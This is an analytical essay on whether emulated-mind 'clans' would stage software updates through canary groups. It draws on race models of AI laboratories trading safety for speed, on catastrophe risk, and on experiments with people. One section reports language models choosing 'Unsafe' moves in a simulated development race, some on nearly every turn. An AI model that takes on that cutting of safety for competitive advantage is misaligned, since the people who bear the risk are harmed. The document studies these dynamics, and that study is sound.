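Suppose a fault makes all the clan's work worthless until someone notices it T days later, and the clan then quickly restores everyone. L is now T. Staging saves p·d·T and loses at least g·T, so it can be worthwhile only if p·d is greater than g. With the numbers used here, p·d is 0.8% and g is 5%, so a clan that can completely undo a fault should update everyone at once and revert if something goes wrong, whatever speed it runs at.

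The case for staging depends on damage that restoring the copies doesn't repair. If that damage is worth X days of output, L is T + X, and with no losses to rivals, staging is worthwhile if X is more than 5.25 times T. For a window of one subjective year, that threshold is about 1.9 days of output. A clan of accountants could easily do that much damage, because restoring its members wouldn't undo the incorrect tax returns they had filed or bring back clients who had left.

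A security hole could do more harm, because restoring the clan doesn't recover a stolen copy. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft, since a thief could enslave or torture the copy or learn her secrets.

Some faults also get into the archive. Beattie and colleagues give the example of a patch that subtly corrupts a file system for a year before anyone notices. A clan with the same problem could go back to a state from before the update, but its members would lose what they had learned since then and might object to losing a year of their lives. Keeping the faulty copies running very slowly in retirement, which Hanson expects to be cheap, might make the loss easier to accept.

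Saved copies help least if the update changes what the accountants want. The managers who would order the restoration are copies of the same woman, and if they had the update too, they may see nothing wrong. To guard against this, a clan could keep some managers on the old state and give them the power to restore everyone else. The clan would then be staging the update among its managers, even if it no longer did so among its accountants.

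### Selection among many clans

Staging could disappear even if no manager did this calculation. If clans that skip it grow faster, they will come to make up most of the economy.

Suppose that some clans always skip and others always stage, that staging catches every fault, and that a fault ruins any clan that gives it to all its copies. With each update, skippers that survive grow by an extra fraction s compared with stagers. If each clan develops its own updates, faults strike independently, and on average one skipper in 100 fails at each update. The skippers as a group gain on the stagers if (1 + s)(1 − p) is greater than 1, or

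s > p / (1 − p)

which comes to about 1.01% when p is 1%.

If a clan reinvests all its output and normally doubles in 30 days, skipping a ten-day wait gives it 5% more output over those days and leaves it about 1.16% larger than a clan that waits. That is barely enough for skipping to spread. If the stagers watch for only a subjective year, skippers gain an edge of 0.04% and slowly lose ground. The two groups would grow equally fast if the wait were about 8.7 days. This calculation leaves out the clients stagers would lose to rivals, which would add to the skippers' edge.

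The result is quite different if the skippers all get their updates from one supplier and the same fault ruins them all. Their probability of surviving 52 updates is 0.99^52, or about 0.59. It falls to 0.37 for 100 updates and below 0.01 for 500. They eventually die out, however large their edge. Survival multiplies from one period to the next, so a single zero wipes out all earlier gains, as *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* notes, citing earlier models of how firms survive.

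Economists and biologists have studied this distinction for decades. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson 1996) showed that when the environment varies, selection favours individuals who mind independent risks less than risks that hit everyone together. Hanson drew attention to this result in a 1997 message, *Evolved Preferences*, long before his book on emulations. He suggested that it might explain why people worry less about car accidents than about war or plague.

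Most shared faults would ruin some skippers and spare others. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, worked out how much such partial disasters matter. If a disaster kills a share k of a group, it slows the group's long-run growth by

−ln(1 − k) / k

times as much as independent deaths at the same average rate. The factor is about 1.5 if 60% die and 4.7 if 99% die, and it rises without limit as k approaches 1. If a shared fault with a probability of 1% per update ruined 99% of skippers, skipping would spread only if its edge were more than about 4.7% per update.

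A population that mixes safe and risky choices can grow faster than one where everyone chooses the same way. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) gives the example of a safe choice that yields two offspring and a risky one that yields either one or five, with equal probability and the same result for everyone who takes it. A population that always plays safe doubles each generation. If everyone takes the risk, it grows by a factor of about 2.24 per generation in the long run, but if only two thirds do, the factor is 2.31.

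A single clan could hedge in the same way. Suppose updating at once gives a copy's line a growth edge of s = 2%, and a fault destroys all updated copies with probability p = 1%. The clan then grows fastest in the long run if it updates a fraction (1 − p) − p/s of its copies at once, which is 49%. With an edge of 1.16%, the fraction is 13%. The clan can restore the proportions before each update by copying. This is staged exposure with a very large canary group, and it works only if the firebreak keeps the fault from spreading to the other copies.

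Selection of this kind favours caution only if cautious clans survive until the fault occurs. With an advantage of 2% per update, clans that skip staging and avoid a fault for 52 updates grow to 2.8 times their original size relative to clans that stage. If wages barely cover the rent, the clans that stage may be bankrupt by then, and a shared fault would ruin all the remaining clans.

### The clan's loss and society's loss

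L covers only what the clan itself loses. Clients, lenders and other clans may lose a further H days' worth. From society's point of view, the business that a waiting clan loses to a rival is not a loss, because the rival gains it. So C drops out, and staging is worthwhile for society if

p · d · (L + H) > g · T

With a ten-day window, that means a total loss of more than 62.5 days. A clan that expects rivals to take two days' worth won't stage the update unless it stands to lose 312.5 days. Competition for clients can therefore make a clan skip staging when society would be better off if it waited, even if nobody outside the clan is harmed.

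Harm to outsiders widens the gap. Suppose a fault would cost the clan 40 days of output and everyone else 60. Staging costs half a day and saves 0.8 days on average across both groups. But the clan's own share of the saving is only 0.32 days, so it will skip staging even if rivals would take none of its clients. Liability for the harm would correct this only if the clan could pay. If its whole future were worth only 50 days of output, staging would save it at most 0.4 days on average, and it would still skip.

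Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of a whole economy that adopts a new technology and learns about its dangers over time. Society does best to adopt it gradually at first and then faster. If the damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, a technology that brings faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Firms that don't bear all the damage don't adopt at the best pace. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. Among clans, a compulsory wait of one subjective year might suit software that only emulations use, but would be far too short for a change whose faults only human customers would notice.

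## What race models predict about speed and care

The calculation above assumed that a waiting clan loses a fixed amount of business to its rivals. But a clan that skips its canary window gives the others a reason to skip theirs. Race models are used to find an equilibrium where such reactions end, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Most of the models below describe companies racing to develop advanced AI, so the prize is usually huge and the disaster usually ruins everybody. Deciding whether to watch a training package for 44 minutes has lower stakes, but it involves the same trade-off between being early and being careful.

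### Cutting safety to win a single race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team that succeeds is therefore as good as winning when e = 0 and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

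For a clan, capability would be how soon it has a good update ready, and safety would be how much of a full canary window it completes before giving the update to everyone.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

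s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when they have more rivals, when they mind losing more, and when capability matters less compared with corner-cutting.

What the teams know also matters. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
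| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader gambles if the second team is close behind. Two well-matched clans that could see each other's release schedules would be in a similar situation to this public case, since each would know that spending a few hours monitoring its own release could lose it the lead.

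The risk depends heavily on e, and the forecasts imply different values for it. In Shulman's market, a clan that comes second loses its hardware, so e is close to 1. In Hanson's forecast, wages are higher and coming second is only disappointing, so e is lower. Halving e in the example with five teams and public capabilities cuts the risk from 67% to 45%.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show how rivals could lower e themselves. Every firm promises to give away a fraction τ of the prize if it wins. If the firms value the causes they fund as much as their own profits, the promise multiplies e by 1 − τ, so pledging half the prize halves e. If they don't value the causes at all, the promise has no effect on safety. Clans in the same trade might get a similar result by insuring each other against losing clients.

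In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't react to what the others do. This describes clans poorly, because they release updates repeatedly and can respond to a rival's haste by rushing too. In a repeated race, knowing what rivals are doing can have the opposite effect.

### When unsafe play spreads although everyone would prefer safety

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two players choose Safe or Unsafe in each of many rounds. Playing Safe slightly lowers a player's payoff, while playing Unsafe avoids that loss and moves the player forward s times as fast. The players share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize, which they split if they tie. A player who has always been Unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one who was Unsafe half the time loses everything with half that probability.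 Some players always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and others start with Safe and then repeat their opponent's last move. Players gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If everyone is Unsafe, players reach the prize s times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would earn more on average by all playing Safe if

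p > 1 − 1/s

This isn't enough for Safe play to spread, because it also has to do well against Unsafe opponents. An Unsafe player takes the whole prize from a Safe one and half of it from another Unsafe one. A Safe player gets half the prize against another Safe one and nothing against an Unsafe one. Adding these up, Unsafe play collects three times as much before allowing for speed and setbacks, so Safe play spreads only if

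p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, Unsafe play takes over and also earns the players more. Above 78%, Safe play takes over. In between, all the players would do better being Safe but end up Unsafe, so a rule requiring safety helps them. With five players instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one Unsafe player, who then wins.

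Skipping canary windows can spread even if it makes a clan only slightly faster. Suppose a clan that skips them gets through its updates 5% faster. Skipping then spreads and leaves all the clans worse off if a clan that always skips has between a 5% and a 68% chance of ruin. At a 1% chance of ruin per update, its chance of ruin over 52 updates is about 41%, well inside that range. The range is so wide because the faster clan takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead.

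In long races, by contrast, the prize is far away, so ordinary earnings matter most, and players who copy their opponent's last move can keep each other Safe. In Han and colleagues' main example, with nobody checking for Unsafe play, these players stay Safe once p exceeds 25%, even though everyone would earn more by playing Unsafe at any p below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But they count only the players' earnings, and the case for encouraging risk is weaker if clients bear part of the harm, as the accountants' clients would.

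A clan that sells bookkeeping by the day is in something like a long race, while clans competing for a single lasting contract are in a short one. The model therefore predicts that skipping staged exposure would spread first in markets where one release can decide who keeps the customers.

### How fear of a shared disaster can hold rivals back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms would slow down without being forced to. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. The level of capability the world can handle safely, called the safety threshold, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the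 risk never falls as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

with α larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profits, its rival's progress lowers them by less, and equal progress benefits both.

In an emulation economy, capability would be the updates a clan has given to all its copies, and the threshold would be the updates that canary groups have cleared. A clan that paces itself releases only updates that have passed the canary window, while one that races releases every update without waiting and accumulates changes that nobody has watched for long enough.

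The results depend on how the risk of racing compares with two numbers. Racing raises capability faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, the profits of each grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). But a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress goes on lowering its profits. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk as λ, the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth. They find three regions:

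- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The extra growth is worth the risk even when both have it, so neither firm would keep to a slower pace for good.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may end up either racing or pacing. Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that will keep racing whatever happens.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

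In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Measured against current profits, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together about 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race, gets 0.340. So the leading firm races if it expects its rival to race, although both would be better off if both paced.

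Greater danger makes restraint easier, because each firm protects itself by protecting the other. When pacing works, the firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits, and then both advance with the threshold. A firm can also threaten to race forever if the other leaves this path, and in the middle region it would want to carry out that threat. Restraint can still fail if the firms start too far above the threshold, since waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and would leave them exposed to danger in the meantime.

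Faster progress on safety also favours pacing. A clan that ran its canaries faster than its other copies would often raise g, leaving less to gain by racing. But if risk rises steadily with the gap, firms may still race when the risk is low enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as they can. Impatience favours racing, because the greatest risks come late in a race and a firm that discounts the future heavily gives them little weight. Capital that earns 2.3% a day would make clans very impatient by present standards, though if the risk above the threshold is constant, the interest rate does not affect the cutoffs.

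All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop in secret and reveal a new capability only when they deploy it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race unseen for the length of the lag and build a lead before its rival can react. In the middle region, if the risk λ never reaches (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing only up to some maximum lag. With the numbers above and constant risk, their formula puts that maximum at about 0.6 units of time. In that time, a secret racer could build a lead that raised its profits 84% above what pacing would have earned. When λ is at least (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

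Clans could easily hide what they do, because updates happen inside their own computers. A rival might notice that a clan's accountants had become quicker but not know whether a canary group had tried the new training first. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps by having an outside evaluator work inside the firm.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

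Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI laboratories, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, while the share for safety stays at 5%. Arriving earlier makes a laboratory more likely to win a commercial prize, with a 55% chance if it is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

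Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce cumulative risk for a laboratory to accept it. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough, because it would just offset the cost of getting the profits a month later. A laboratory choosing for itself would require 8.3 points, 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the risk that its own research adds, which triples the required reduction from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition, since a month's delay also gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. A clan would apply a similar threshold to each extra hour of canary window.

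| Who sets the pace | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

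Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then made competition in the model just strong enough for three laboratories to choose that pace. The 69 months under a common rule is a result of the model. A milder rule that allows at most 12 months of delay gives a period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Removing the contest while laboratories still ignore the risk they impose on others closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories already count all the risk they create, removing the contest closes only the last 39%. The order matters because the contest and the neglect of risk to others multiply each other's effects. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. For updates with modest risks,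 then, a clan's neglect of harm to others might matter more than the contest for clients.

One laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. Likewise, a clan that kept its canary windows while its competitors skipped theirs would remove little of the shared risk.

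Better safety work also achieves less than expected, because the laboratories respond by going faster. Requiring all three to devote 25% of their computing to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%, but they put the remaining 75% into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed cuts the chance to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but doesn't limit speed, will not slow the race. Clans that got better at spotting faults might similarly shorten their canary windows.

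Laboratories slow down if they all publish every finding immediately. They then build on the same body of knowledge and none can get ahead, so there is no race. Each laboratory's research also advances all of them and adds to the risk they all run, so each takes the whole of that risk into account when choosing its pace. They end up moving at the same pace as under the common rule. Publishing late or keeping some research private brings back part of the race.

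Clans would find this hard to copy if, as Shulman expects, some of their best improvements suit only one mind. Sharing the other improvements would also spread their faults. The clans could stage each release, with one clan serving as the canary group for the others, but they would need to agree on which clan went first.

### The number of rivals

Hanson's forecast has about a thousand clans doing most of the work, many more players than these models usually have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how the number of competitors affects the race. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. Dividing the same total among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though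 each expects winning to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate".

Extra resources always speed up the race, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. By analogy, a clan with two rivals might use cheaper hardware to run a larger canary group, while a clan with twenty would be more likely to use it to release sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing to a slower pace, because its rivals then slow down too. Gan's model suggests such gains are limited, since rivals only partly match the slowdown.

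In most of the models, more rivals mean less care. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. In Gan's model, whether extra laboratories speed each other up depends on how risk is divided. If each new laboratory adds its own full share of risk, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories in his main example and then declines, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

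With a thousand teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a safety level of 0.2% when μ = 2 and e = 1. The model assumes that one team takes everything, whereas most of a thousand clans would go on earning something after a rival's good release, so this figure is not a forecast for emulations. Specialisation also reduces the number of rivals each clan faces, because an accountancy clan competes with other accountants and hardly at all with bridge designers.

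### When a bad update ruins only the clan that skipped

All these models, except the main version of Han and colleagues' model, assume that a disaster hurts every player. But a bad training package might well ruin the accountants who took it and leave their rivals unharmed, or even better off.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows what sharing does to the decision to go first. Two players can each deploy a technology worth V at a cost of I. It works with probability π and otherwise costs each player D. If the first to deploy takes the whole market, it expects

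πV − (1 − π)D − I

while the player who waited expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it drops out when a player compares going first with coming second. Each will deploy as soon as V exceeds I/π, however terrible the disaster would be.

With I = 10, π = 0.9 and D = 100, the players rush once V passes 11.1, although the first mover's expected payoff is negative until V reaches 22.2. If only the player who deployed bears the loss from a disaster, coming second is worth zero, and nobody goes first until V reaches 22.2. Tan proposes a law that would create this kind of private loss by requiring firms to put up capital, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate.

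The same change can be made to Armstrong and colleagues' race. In their version, a team that skimped on safety and lost the race suffers nothing for skimping. A clan that gives all its copies a faulty update suffers whether or not the update wins it any clients. So let each team escape ruin with a probability equal to its own safety level, and let ruin affect nobody else. Full safety is then an equilibrium if

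e/μ ≤ 1 − e(1 − 1/n)

With μ = 1, e = 0.5 and five teams that don't know anyone's capability, the original model gives a safety level of 40%. In the changed version, all five teams choose full safety, and would do so with any number of rivals. But with e = 1, safety is 20% in both versions, because a team that gets nothing for coming second has no reason to protect itself against ruin in a race it is going to lose.

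Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared personal with shared setbacks. In a short race, sharing the setback doesn't change the thresholds, because a Safe player who meets an Unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. In a long race, sharing the setback makes Unsafe play more common. In their example without detection, players who copy their opponent's last move stay Safe when the risk of a setback is above 25% if the setback is personal, but only above 50% if it is fully shared. Language models later played a version of this race in which only the winner risks a setback, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

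Gan's figures support this. Laboratories that still compete for the prize but count all the risk from their own research use 3.1% of their computing for capability instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is the exception, because its restraint comes from fear of a disaster that the rivals share. The result changes if each firm runs a separate, constant risk of 0.9 whenever it is above the threshold, and the survivor stops losing profits to a ruined rival. With the numbers from their example, racing together is then worth about 0.43 to each firm, compared with 0.40 for pacing. Each firm might outlive the other and have the market to itself, so the threat of a race no longer deters either of them. With these numbers, racing replaces pacing throughout the middle region. When the risk is above 1, each firm still holds back, whatever the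 other does.

Confining the damage to one clan removes a reason for clans to restrain each other but gives each a stronger reason to restrain itself. The second effect probably matters more for staged exposure, because a canary window protects the clan that uses it even if every rival has stopped using one. The clan must be able to tolerate coming second for a while, however. It usually could at Hanson's wages but often could not at Shulman's, in which case clans would skip their canary windows even though they alone would suffer from a fault.

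Some faults could still hit many clans at once, such as a supplier's bad module or a security hole in the program that runs everyone's brain model. Bova and colleagues point out that even a local disaster would hurt all firms equally if it led to a complete ban on the technology. If clans expected regulators to halt everyone's updates after one clan collapsed, they would have a reason to care about each other's canary windows. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, a bad enough halt could keep them all careful as long as each could see what the others were doing.

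## Experiments and field studies of care under competition

In race models, players find their best strategy or at least copy whatever earns the most, but people in real contests may do neither. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a version of the Safe-or-Unsafe race that Han and colleagues had modelled. Economists have also studied care in real trades, such as mapping proteins and testing cars, by comparing projects or places with more and fewer rivals. People in these studies had to decide how much time or business to give up for the sake of care, as a clan does when it keeps a canary window, though none had to decide whether to try an update on a few copies first.

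### A race for two pounds

The players met online in pairs, each in the role of a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

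A player who won or tied after always playing Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. As in Han and colleagues' model, the risk fell in proportion to how often the player had chosen Safe. Losers faced no such risk, which makes Unsafe play more tempting than skipping a canary window would be.

A single Unsafe move could greatly increase a player's expected earnings. If two players in the 90% group are Safe for all nine rounds, each earns 59 units. If one of them plays Unsafe once, the half-step lead wins the whole prize and the risk of a setback is only 10%, so that player expects about 99 units. In the 10% group, the player would expect about 109. The maximum risk therefore hardly changes the incentive to play Unsafe once, but it matters a great deal to a player who is always Unsafe. A player in the 90% group who was Unsafe in all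 nine rounds against a Safe rival would expect only 12 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. People's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, also did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

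The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, where people played Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The lower risk may not have caused the difference, because the researchers recruited this group later than the others and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups.

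Theory predicts a much bigger response to risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that an evolutionary model of the same game, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more, predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match their own version of the model to people's behaviour only by assuming that players took very little notice of which strategies earned more. That assumption may be realistic, since only about £2 was at stake.

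### Copying a rival and falling behind

After finding no support for their predictions, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made after the first round. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they chose what to analyse after seeing the main results. Anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some that are statistically significant by chance, so exploratory results are weak evidence for a theory, though they are a good reason to run another experiment.

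The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. If the rival had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would play it 65% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had played Safe, each step of lead reduced the tendency to play Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). On that estimate, if a player who was level would play Unsafe half the time, a player one step behind would do so 57% of the time and a player one step ahead 43%. But the effect is no longer significant if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. It also reverses after a round in which the player had played Unsafe and the rival Safe, with players who were further ahead more likely to play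 Unsafe again.

The kind of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives coefficients of 0.282 for the rival's last move and −0.286 for the lead, neither quite significant at the usual 5% level. None of the regressions explains much of what people did. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that a program trained on the state of the game predicted people's next move with a balanced accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

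Even when one player seemed to imitate the other, the first player's move may not have caused the second's, because both had lived through the same earlier rounds. Everybody in the experiment also had a rival, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Someone playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe, because it was faster and paid more each round. The results do fit earlier tournament experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which people took more risks when the winner got most of the prize and when they were unlikely to win.

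If clans imitated each other in this way, one clan that skipped its canary window could lead several others to skip theirs. But the players saw every move their rival made, whereas a clan might mistake a rival's well-tested update for a hasty one.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the most cautious, GPT-5-nano, played Unsafe 17% of the time, and the least cautious, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played it 83% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 played it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves for people and for five of the models at each level of maximum risk. Each model had only 20 players at each level, and the figures for people leave out the first round.

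| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on almost every move when the risk was low and on almost none when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did on average, but its rival's previous move affected its choices much less than it affected theirs.

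Players running on the same model behaved much more alike than people did. A clustering program sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns, leaving about an eighth of the players unsorted. People showed all eleven patterns, but every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. Each emulation clan would descend from one person, so the average of 340 volunteers poorly predicts what any one clan would do, since some volunteers played Safe nearly all the time and others almost never. Competition would also select among the clans. Human winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, as expected given that Unsafe moves are faster. This suggests that the most successful clans might be less careful than the average person.

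The models were also easy to sway. Telling a model that it was playing an executive with a large appetite for risk, instead of a very small one, raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played (a correlation of −0.015). An emulation would presumably be harder to sway with a sentence than a language model is, but an update can change a mind much more deeply. Something in one update might make a clan's managers less willing to stage the next one.

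A model can choose a move without understanding the game. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through different stories. Several of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe.

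That model's moves are weak evidence of how it weighs speed against safety. The other models did not take the audit, so it is unclear how well they followed the game. People had to pass a comprehension test before playing, and a working emulation would probably follow the game about as well as the person it came from. The human results are therefore the better guide to how emulated managers would decide, even though the stakes were small.

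The researchers also ran races of three, four and five players with two of the language models. Most theoretical models of races predict that players take less care as the number of rivals grows, but neither language model showed a steady trend. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races of three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The test was weak because there were ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs in each round changed with the number of players.

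### Rushed work on proteins

Structural biologists, like other scientists, compete to publish first. They often work out the shape of a protein by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, then deposit the result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive includes objective measures of quality, such as how fine the detail is and how well the proposed shape fits the data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used it to study 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind deposited.

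The researchers could not see how much competition a team had expected, so they predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of these predictions, with unpromising ones at the 10th. About 6% of the unpromising structures were in a race, with two teams working on the same protein at once, and the rate was nearly 4 percentage points higher for promising ones. Teams took about two and a half months, or 11%, less time to go from collecting the data to depositing the result for promising structures. The promising structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

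The difficulty of mapping promising proteins seems to explain little of the gap in quality. Allowing for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only a tenth. The gap also doesn't seem to be due only to careless scientists choosing famous proteins, because it was still about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared structures by the same lead scientist. The difference in time was no longer significant in that comparison.

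Their most convincing check used structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If difficulty alone explained the poorer work on promising proteins, quality should have fallen equally for both kinds of team. It fell by about 0.26 standard deviations for the structural-genomics groups and 0.65 for other scientists. The difference of about 0.4 is a reasonable estimate of competition's effect on quality, provided that difficulty affects both kinds of team equally. The structural-genomics groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them.

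Hill and Stein added a survey experiment with scientists in several fields that randomly varied how much competition a project seemed to face. Scientists who thought the competition was strong worked faster and did fewer quality checks. The random assignment is a strength of the study, although people don't always behave in the laboratory as they do in a survey.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though winners got more attention. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take more care when losing is nearly as good as winning. But scientists rushed even though losing was far from ruinous, which suggests that clans might rush at Hanson's wages as well as at Shulman's.

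But the scientists did not abandon care altogether. An 11% cut would shorten a ten-day canary window to a little under nine days. The loss of quality seems large for so little time saved, possibly because scientists may also have hurried growing their crystals, a stage whose length the archive does not record. They also rushed the most valuable work most, which is a problem for staged exposure because a clan's most valuable updates are likely to be the ones that most need watching.

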